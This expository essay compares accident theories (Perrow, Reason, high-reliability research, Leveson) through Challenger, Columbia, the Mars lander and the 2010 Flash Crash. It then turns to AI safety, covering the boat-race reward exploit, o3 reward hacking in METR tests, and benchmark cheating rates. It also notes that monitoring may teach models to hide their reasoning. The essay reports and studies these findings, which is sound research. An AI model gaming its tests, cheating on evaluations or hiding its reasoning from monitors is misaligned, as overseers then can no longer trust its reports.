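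The process is also hard to recognize while it is going on, because every ambitious engineering project accepts some departures from plan. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers at any one time, for just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. A manager who treated every waiver as an emergency would never launch anything. With the rings, though, the engineers had set a limit, the damage exceeded it, and they found an explanation that allowed them to continue. Somebody could have looked for that more specific sign before the accident.

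In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA had known for two decades that the tank shed foam, and had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. *Columbia* supports Vaughan's theory more strongly than *Challenger* can, since she published the theory seven years before the 2003 accident. The official investigation board also found that the organizational causes were much the same as *Challenger*'s. Its agreement with Vaughan is not wholly independent, because the board hired her as a consultant and she wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

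### Why Perrow left Challenger out

Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident because he thought managers had made avoidable mistakes, and he had excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl for the same reason. In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he also disagreed with Vaughan. He thought managers had used their power to overrule the engineers, and that explaining the launch by culture obscured this. Many readers nevertheless thought Challenger had proved Perrow right. In March 2000 a reviewer in *Technology Review* wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger had "borne out perfectly" his warnings about complexity and tight coupling.

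The physical evidence supports him. The commission found that one joint had failed and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed. Engineers had also anticipated the sequence. In 1982 they wrote in NASA's list of critical parts that a leak at this joint could burn through the metal, burst the case and kill the crew. In Perrow's terms, this makes Challenger a component failure accident.

One interaction was of the kind Perrow describes, since the leak test made holes in the putty and so damaged the seals it was meant to check. But the engineers had worked this out by 1984. Perrow's wide definition of a system can also fairly be read to include the organizations themselves, so someone could argue that Thiokol's doubts, Marshall's impatience and Aldrich's ignorance combined in a way that nobody foresaw. But the launch was not tightly coupled, because NASA had called off the previous day's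 attempt over crosswinds and could have waited again for warmer weather.

### Reason's organizational accident

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason called accidents like Challenger organizational accidents and distinguished them from individual ones. In an individual accident, such as a fall from a ladder, a person or a small group is often both the cause and the victim. Organizational accidents are rarer and often catastrophic. They have many causes, involving people at different levels of an organization, and they can harm people who had nothing to do with the work.

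Reason pictured a hazardous organization as protected by several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and trained staff. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese. Some come from active failures, which are errors and violations by the people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as a badly placed gauge, a staff shortage or a rule that nobody can follow. Designers, managers or regulators create these conditions, which may do no harm for years. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up and the hazard passes through every layer.

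Most of the causes of the Challenger accident already existed as latent conditions by the evening of 27 January. In 1973 NASA had chosen Thiokol mainly for its low cost, although the evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design and development. The joint opened under pressure, NASA flew it under the waiver, and the reviews did not bring the problem to senior officials. The teleconference that evening was another layer of defence that failed.

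Perrow defines a system accident by how its failures interact, while Reason defines an organizational accident by where its causes lie, so an event can be one without being the other. Challenger was an organizational accident but not a system accident, because one component failed in the way engineers had feared. Three Mile Island was a system accident that also fits Reason's description, because valves were left closed after maintenance and the manufacturer sent out a warning too late. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason had already discussed Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger together as cases of latent errors. Of these four, Perrow accepted only Three Mile Island as a system accident.

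James Reason believed that managers could find and correct many latent conditions before an accident, but never all of them. He also warned that the number of minor injuries is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. For example, a company may have few falls and cuts while its pressure valves corrode.

His approach has a weakness that Perrow had noticed in accident investigations. Organizations that have not had disasters often have the same faults as those that have. An investigator who looks far enough back will always find a budget cut or a poor decision. Reason later asked whether investigators were searching too widely for causes. He noted that distant causes are hard for managers to control and do little to distinguish an organization about to have an accident from any other.

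### Organizations with good records

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organizations that did dangerous work but rarely had disasters. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. Roberts called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later applied this research to artificial intelligence.

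The researchers thought that these organizations shared several habits. Their leaders agreed on giving safety a high priority. They duplicated equipment and people, so that on a carrier at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft. They learned from simulations and stories as well as from mistakes. They also combined a chain of command with local authority, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could call off a landing. Perrow had doubted that an organization could be centralized and decentralized at once, but carriers seemed to be both.

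*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the researchers selected organizations because of their good records. This does not show that the habits produced the records, or that other organizations would benefit from copying them. The organizations were also less tightly coupled than the researchers supposed. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The carriers were on peacetime exercises and could delay flights in bad weather. The sailor's authority also extends only to making the safer choice, which requires little knowledge of what is happening elsewhere.

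Dulac and colleagues add that Roberts's definition excludes almost no organization, because one can imagine a failure for every second of a dangerous activity. They propose comparing accident rates instead. By that measure, landing on an aircraft carrier is riskier than many other hazardous activities.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched military records for near misses and found many.

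One of them happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air force installation in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and took it for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills, so they believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights.

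The incident fits Perrow's theory well, since a safety alarm combined with a wiring error in a way nobody anticipated. Sagan concluded that the theory was the better guide to this history. He also found that military organizations often learned little from such events, because people had reasons to protect their reputations. Yet the officer on the runway acted as the high-reliability school would hope. Leveson and colleagues remark that one can read Sagan's incidents as evidence of luck or of strong defences.

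Leveson and colleagues have a similar complaint about Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling. It places nuclear weapons and airliners in the most dangerous corner despite their good safety records, and it places mining low even though mining has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' positions from how often they had accidents, in which case the chart would partly assume what it was supposed to explain. Leveson and colleagues would rate individual designs, because two plants in the same industry can differ greatly in coupling.

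### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson's main objection to both schools is that they confuse reliability with safety. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what it is specified to do for a given time under given conditions, while she and her colleagues define safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is safe but produces nothing.

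They think Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both assume that something must fail before an accident can happen. Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, sensors, engines and software all did what their specifications required, but the designers had overlooked how these parts would interact.

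The same can happen with people's decisions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium. In an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which Leveson and colleagues cite, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, but none could see how those decisions would combine.

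Duplicating parts protects against random failures but not against a mistake in the design. In Challenger, which Dulac and colleagues use as an example, the cold affected both O-rings, so their failures were not independent. The second ring also made managers more confident about launching. Leveson and her colleagues think Perrow was right about redundancy but wrong to conclude that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, because engineers have better methods. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that need not affect each other, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. This criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommended simpler and more modular designs. The two sides disagree mainly about how much such methods can achieve.

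In her accident model, STAMP, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers and managers first set limits for the system, such as keeping a lander's engines on until it reaches the ground. They then arrange for someone or something at each level, from software to regulators, to enforce those limits and receive accurate information about the process. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate or weakens over time. Dulac and colleagues apply the model to Walkerton, a Canadian town where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials continued to believe the water was better than it was.

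Perrow could accept much of this. He counted design among the things that can fail, so he might have called the lander's loss an interaction between an ordinary signal and a design error. The dispute is then partly about words, but the wording affects where investigators look, and if they search for a part that broke, they will find nothing wrong with the lander.

Leveson defines an accident as an unwanted and unplanned event that leads to a loss, whether of life, property or a mission. This includes the losses of the lander and Challenger, and it would include an office robot breaking a vase while working to specification. It excludes the alarm at Volk Field and the shuttle flights that returned with burned seals. Leveson calls conditions that could lead to a loss "hazards". Her method of analysis starts from these, so engineers can use it before an accident happens.

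## The cleaning robot and the boat race, 2016: harm from the wrong objective

The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its software did what the specification required. Similarly, a learning system whose objective function leaves out something important may cause damage because its training worked. Amodei and colleagues described this problem in 2016, and late that year OpenAI published a demonstration of it using a boat in a video game.

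### Three definitions in one paper

The three definitions of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* differ on whether the harm has to be unexpected, and also on whether anyone has to have made a mistake. Three mishaps with the cleaning robot show the second difference:

| Mishap | Abstract: "poor design" | Introduction: a machine learning error | Overview: "harmful and unexpected results" |
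|---|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks a vase because its objective covers only cleaning. | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| A cheap wheel seizes, and the robot falls downstairs onto a visitor. | Accident | Not an accident | Accident |
| A robot with a sensible objective and careful training throws away a hearing aid that a visitor dropped. | Not an accident | Not an accident | Accident |

The overview gives the broadest definition and notes that such situations arise in almost any engineering discipline. The rest follows the introduction's narrower definition, since the paper's five research problems all concern the objective or the learning process.

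Amodei and colleagues never say why they chose the word "accident", but it helped them separate their subject from privacy, security, fairness and the economic effects of AI. They strongly supported work on those topics and acknowledged that many of them overlapped with accidents. The word also let them discuss badly chosen objectives without arguing about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions.

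They also noted that public discussions often called reducing accident risk "AI safety". A reader could easily conclude that any harm outside their definition of an accident was not a safety problem.

### The vase, with numbers

The paper sorts its five problems by where the process goes wrong. Two come from a wrong objective, one from an objective that is impractical to check often, and two from the learning itself.

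A negative side effect is damage that the objective ignores. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching a spill and cleaning it up, and loses one point for each second it takes to get there. If $t$ is the time in seconds, its stated reward is

$$R = 20 - t.$$

The owner also cares about the furniture. Say a broken vase costs the owner 50 points and a smashed laptop 200. The true value of a route is then

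$$V = 20 - t - 50v - 200l,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise, and $l$ does the same for the laptop. The robot can take three routes:

| Route | Seconds | Stated reward | Stated reward with a vase penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, through the vase | 4 | 16 | −34 | −34 |
| Over a power cable, pulling a laptop off a desk | 5 | 15 | 15 | −185 |
| Around the furniture | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

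The route through the vase has the highest stated reward, so training on that reward favours it, even though the route around the furniture has the highest true value. Breaking the vase saves two seconds and leaves the owner 48 points worse off.

If the designer adds a penalty of 50 for breaking the vase, the best-scoring route runs over the cable instead, and the owner loses a laptop. Amodei and colleagues make this point without numbers. A designer can penalize breaking the vase, but an office contains many things like it, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

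*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a condition under which a wrong objective does limited damage. If the stated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value on every available route, the route with the highest stated reward is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best one, because the stated reward can overrate the chosen route by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best route by at most $\varepsilon$.

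In the example, the original reward is wrong by 200 on the cable route, so the condition guarantees only that the loss is at most 400. The error is zero on the route around the furniture, so an engineer who tested only that route would think the reward was perfect. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the behaviour that optimization finds.

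Amodei and colleagues would rather penalize damage in general than list every object the robot might break, but general penalties have problems too. If the robot loses points whenever the room differs from how it started, it will try to stop people from changing the room. Engineers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also be harmful, for example if the robot stops while carrying a heavy box.

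Another idea is to penalize the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One measure of influence is the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores very low on this measure because it offers only two choices. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash the vase so that it no longer had the option of breaking it later.

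### Rewards without the work

A robot that causes a side effect still does its job, whereas a robot that hacks its reward earns it without doing the job, for example by switching off its vision.

The paper describes several other ways this can happen. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may indicate how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. A reward can also reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular. Finally, some sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it.

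*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless feedback loop in ChatGPT. OpenAI tried to give the chatbot a "nerdy" personality, and the system that scored its answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their answers to train new models, so several versions kept mentioning goblins.

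### Costly checks and bad learning

Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but checking whether the system has met it takes too long to do often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Its owner could judge its work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. The robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

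Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight. They suggest showing the robot its true reward only occasionally while still judging it on all its work, so that it has to learn which easily observed signs predict the true reward. They expect such a robot to avoid hiding dirt under a rug, because that would make the owner's reaction a worse guide to the true reward.

The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program fixed rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which becomes less likely as the agent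 takes on more complicated work.

The other problem is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in deployment. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office cat with soap. Safety checks that rely on machine learning may also fail in the same unfamiliar conditions, without warning.

A real case can belong to more than one of these categories. Rogero describes a study in which researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, so they scored well in training but did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but it is equally a failure under distributional shift.

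### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they used the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

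They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players without having to finish the race.

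The game's makers had designed the score for people, most of whom try to finish a race even if they get no points for it. The score worked for players who already wanted to finish, but the agent had only the score. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described the reward for hitting targets as an extra one, added to help the agent learn. By OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's ordinary score, and the mistake was to assume that it measured how well the agent raced.

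The boat race was not an accident under any of the paper's three definitions, because it did no harm. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but presented it as a warning about more serious uses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI, still lists it as an unintentional incident after deployment, although it was a laboratory experiment.

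OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations, adding a little human feedback, or training on many games so that an agent could infer that finishing the race matters. It admitted that the last method could also go wrong, because an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and then apply this where mistakes do more harm.

Researchers soon reproduced the pattern in simpler settings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of small test environments, some of which score an agent on a separate measure as well as the reward it sees. Two standard learning agents became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the other measure. The researchers expected this because the agents weren't designed to handle the difference.

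### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Current language models can write and run code, which gives them many more ways to obtain a score than the boat-racing agent had. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model eventually reward hacked in every run of one research task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the group of tasks that included this one as in a second group, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first group. METR noted that differences in difficulty or in the software around the model might also explain the gap.

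Instructions meant to prevent reward hacking made little difference. In METR's results, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer would have intended. All the reported rates are multiples of five, which suggests small batches of runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

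In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had proposed planting weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and watching whether it did. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, used much the same idea to test nine AI agents. In one test, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and a planted file contains the answer. Noticing the file is allowed, but trying to read or use it counts as cheating. The overall rate, averaged over ten categories of task, ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. (One category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards a user's opinion, so the average is not purely a rate of cheating.)

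Opus 5.5, which had the best average, never cheated in five of the categories but tried to in 62% of the mathematics runs. Cheating also depended heavily on the software through which a model worked. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

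Other tests give different rates because they offer different temptations:

- In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Seven agents took them in between 20.8% and 76.1% of cases, and a warning in the prompt lowered the average by only about 6 percentage points.
- The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. The institute considered these rates lower bounds.
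- Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%.

Of the three models in both the Gray Swan and CheatBench results, Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests, which suggests that the tests measure a real difference between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from those two companies took the first seven places in Gray Swan's comparison.

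It is unclear whether reward hacking gets worse as models improve, and Rogero finds the evidence mixed. Phan and colleagues found that two older models cheated less than three newer ones on matched tasks, even when the older models had found the planted clue. But the British institute saw no clear link between reward hacking and capability, and thought the details of training mattered more.

It is also hard to show that these failures come from a wrong objective, as the boat's did. The boat's training reward was the score everyone could see. A language model learns from many rewards and then works on tasks with their own scores, so cheating on a test doesn't show that the model is maximizing its training reward. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise checking whether each failure came from the objective, the learning or the execution before blaming the objective. Rogero cites one piece of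 direct evidence, an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to exploit, and they can monitor the notes that models write while working. But training a model against the monitor may teach it to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to disobey instructions. This has helped, though researchers don't fully understand why. Rogero concludes that nobody has a fix that will keep working as models become more capable.

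### Harm without a broken part

In the boat race, the game counted points correctly, the training procedure improved the score, and the agent steered well enough to beat most people on points. Sienicki and Sienicki use "accidental" in a sense that fits cases like this, where the components work. They mean that the harm was unintended, not that the system acted at random or that every component malfunctioned. They add that a system can carry out an unsafe plan reliably, which resembles Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

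A wrong objective is closer to Leveson's account of the lander than to a system accident, because a single robot can break the vase after a single designer leaves one term out of its objective. The example also leaves out the people who work around the robot, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized this narrow focus.

Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes, such as the difficulty of measuring what people want, and that these deserve research. They did not think more careful designers would be enough. Fully solving reward hacking seemed very difficult to them, but they expected better methods to reduce it, and the large differences between current models suggest that training can do so. One of their arguments is close to Perrow's. They argued that the more complicated an agent is, the more likely it is that some exploit exists. But they meant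 complexity within the agent and its possible strategies, while Perrow meant complexity in the connections between the parts of a plant.

Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents. Similarly, the penalty for breaking the vase led the robot to drive over the cable. At the Fermi reactor, a piece of metal added for safety happened to come loose and block the coolant. But the robot's detour does not depend on chance, because the cable route now has the highest score. An engineer who runs the trained robot in a realistic office will probably see the laptop fall on the first day, whereas a nuclear plant can run for years before the wrong combination of valves, lights and pumps fails.

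## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the claim that AI accidents are "normal"

On 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trading programs involved seem to have done what their owners set them up to do, like the robot that breaks the vase. But there were many programs, owned by competing firms and responding to each other's trades, so the Flash Crash is a much better candidate for a system accident than the broken vase.

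In 2018 Matthijs Maas, a researcher at Copenhagen University's law faculty, argued that AI systems in general are prone to "normal accidents". The Flash Crash is a good test of his argument because the program at its centre followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

### The sale of 75,000 contracts

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. Their staffs gave the standard account of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), though the commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

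The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. Barclays had supplied the program, but the fund company chose the settings, according to a New York Times story reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

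The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. Its staff then entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then reduced it by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all trading. The fund's program counted this as volume and sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

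A simplified model shows how much the speed of the sale depended on other people's programs. Let $B$ be the number of contracts that other traders exchange each minute for their own reasons. Suppose that each contract the fund sells changes hands $m$ times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. The volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}.$$

If $0.09m$ is less than 1, the volume settles at $B/(1 - 0.09m)$, and the fund sells 9% of that each minute, which is about $0.10B$ when $m = 1$, $0.16B$ when $m = 5$, and $0.9B$ when $m = 10$. When $m = 12$, the volume never settles, and the fund sells more every minute. The fund company chose the 9% but had no control over $m$.

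The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes starting at 2:41. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The fund's program carried on until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery.

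Meanwhile the trouble had spread to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares used programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could investigate. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market completely.

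Some firms were required to keep quoting prices and had done so with token offers that nobody was supposed to accept. These were now the only offers left for some shares, so many trades went through at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. By the end of the day the main indices were down about 3%.

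### Other explanations

The high-frequency traders may not have behaved unusually. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis that week. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and found that the relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price did not change during the crash. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, even on a normal day.

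This agrees with most of the staffs' account but is not an independent check. The staffs had relied partly on an early version of the same analysis, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that the problem lay in the connections between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line, so someone selling futures in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers of shares in New York. If arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only local buyers. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that the stocks whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

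In April 2015 the British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his house. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts his alleged profits at $40 million. The CFTC claimed that he had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not settle whether he helped cause the crash.

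Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and two professors at the University of California, Santa Cruz, examined the day's trading at millisecond resolution and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016). They found the data consistent with the staffs' explanation of a large sale in a weak market. If Sarao did contribute, the event was partly misuse. Even then, he would have wanted other traders to misjudge the market, but had no obvious reason to want shares to sell for a penny.

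### One bad rule or many connected programs?

People disagreed from the start about whether one trader or the whole market was at fault. In *The Telltale Trade*, a column for the financial technology press, Daly blamed an "inopportune trade" by a seller who did not know how few buyers there were, and denied that there was a systemic cause. He also questioned using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for such a large order. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, published in Nautilus, compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant.

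Daly's view resembles the machine learning account of accidents. The fund company wanted to sell without losing too much money, but the rule it gave the program did not include price. The rule used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, much as someone might judge how much cleaning was done by how much bleach was used. The staffs drew the same lesson, that high volume is not a reliable sign of willing buyers when prices are moving violently. The definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still doesn't apply, because the program followed a fixed rule and nothing suggests that it learned from data.

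But many sellers used rules like this. According to Nautilus, a firm might make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. On 6 May the same kind of rule operated in a thin market, where high-frequency traders passed contracts around and arbitrageurs carried the fall into shares. Shares then had their own crisis while the E-mini was already recovering. A missing price limit explains why the sale was so fast, but not why someone could sell a share in a large company for a penny.

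The pauses are the strongest evidence for Perrow's view. Each firm had a sensible safety device that stopped its trading in strange conditions. When many of these devices operated at once, buyers disappeared, leaving only the token prices. The five-second pause in Chicago had the opposite effect because it stopped everyone, which gave buyers time to return while nobody could sell. Such a large effect from a five-second pause shows that the market was very tightly coupled.

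The crash fits Perrow's theory well, except that nothing obviously broke. To apply the theory, one has to count the choice of selling rule as a failure, and perhaps the shortage of buyers too. Leveson's account of accidents needs no such adjustment, because it allows for sound parts that interact badly.

The two explanations lead to different fixes, and both are useful. A price limit would have stopped this sale and required a few lines of code at one company. The SEC instead worked with the exchanges to add slack across the market. Under a trial scheme, trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The pause would also cover crashes that start in other ways.

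### Maas's argument

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) divides the problems of governing AI into use and accident. He worries that regulators who picture accidents involving factory robots, driverless cars or rude chatbots will underestimate what could happen when many opaque systems are connected. He mentions flash crashes as a known type of failure, and fears a "flash war" in which competing military systems escalate before anyone can stop them.

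Maas argues that AI systems are complex and opaque, so their operators cannot fully understand them. They also act quickly and are tightly coupled, so errors are hard to stop. The people who develop and run them have goals besides safety, such as meeting a deadline. Competition makes all of this worse, because keeping up with rivals requires more speed and rivals may try to deceive or hack the system. Maas concludes that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

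He allows two exceptions. The first is when people must act on the system's output before anything irreversible can happen. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but a court takes time to act on its advice, so someone could notice the bias. The second is when everyone involved wants the system to be safe, as in healthcare or transport, and is therefore willing to share lessons. Neither exception applies on a battlefield, where each side gains from acting faster than the other.

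Maas includes "black-boxed" processing units among the features that make a system complex. Modern neural networks are black boxes, since even their designers cannot easily say why they gave a particular answer. But Perrow's interactive complexity concerns how the parts of a system can affect one another. For example, a network might look at a chest X-ray and print "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a doctor to read. Nobody may understand its calculations, but it has one input and one output, and if it makes a mistake, the consequences follow in an order that a hospital manager could describe.

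Anyone could understand the 9% rule in the fund's selling program, but nobody foresaw what it would do in combination with thousands of other accounts. The crash could still have happened if every program in the market had been equally easy to read.

Maas has some support from Perrow, who listed poorly understood processes and indirect measurements among the sources of complexity. An opaque model in the middle of a large system would make it harder to tell which part had failed. Maas also rightly notes that operators may not recognize a near miss, because they don't know what one would look like. These are reasons to expect that an opaque part will make a complex system worse, but they don't show that an opaque part makes a system complex.

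Some of his other evidence has the same problem. He cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which is evidence that parts will fail, but not that the failures will interact. He also says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures, because it may be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or a virus. Uncertainty about the source of an error is a separate problem from common-mode failure, which in Perrow's theory happens when a component that serves several subsystems fails and disrupts all of them. The equivalent in AI would be a hundred companies' products failing on the same day because they were all built on the same model.

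Maas's argument about speed is stronger, at least for markets and cyberspace. But a model's speed does not determine how tightly coupled the system around it is. The X-ray network may take a tenth of a second, while the doctor may not read its output until hours later. If the hospital connects the network to a machine that gives drugs automatically, the coupling becomes much tighter, even though the network has not changed.

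Coupling is therefore often a decision about deployment. The staffs similarly observed that the fund company could choose how much human judgment to include. It could have gone through an intermediary, entered its orders by hand, or used a program that factored in price.

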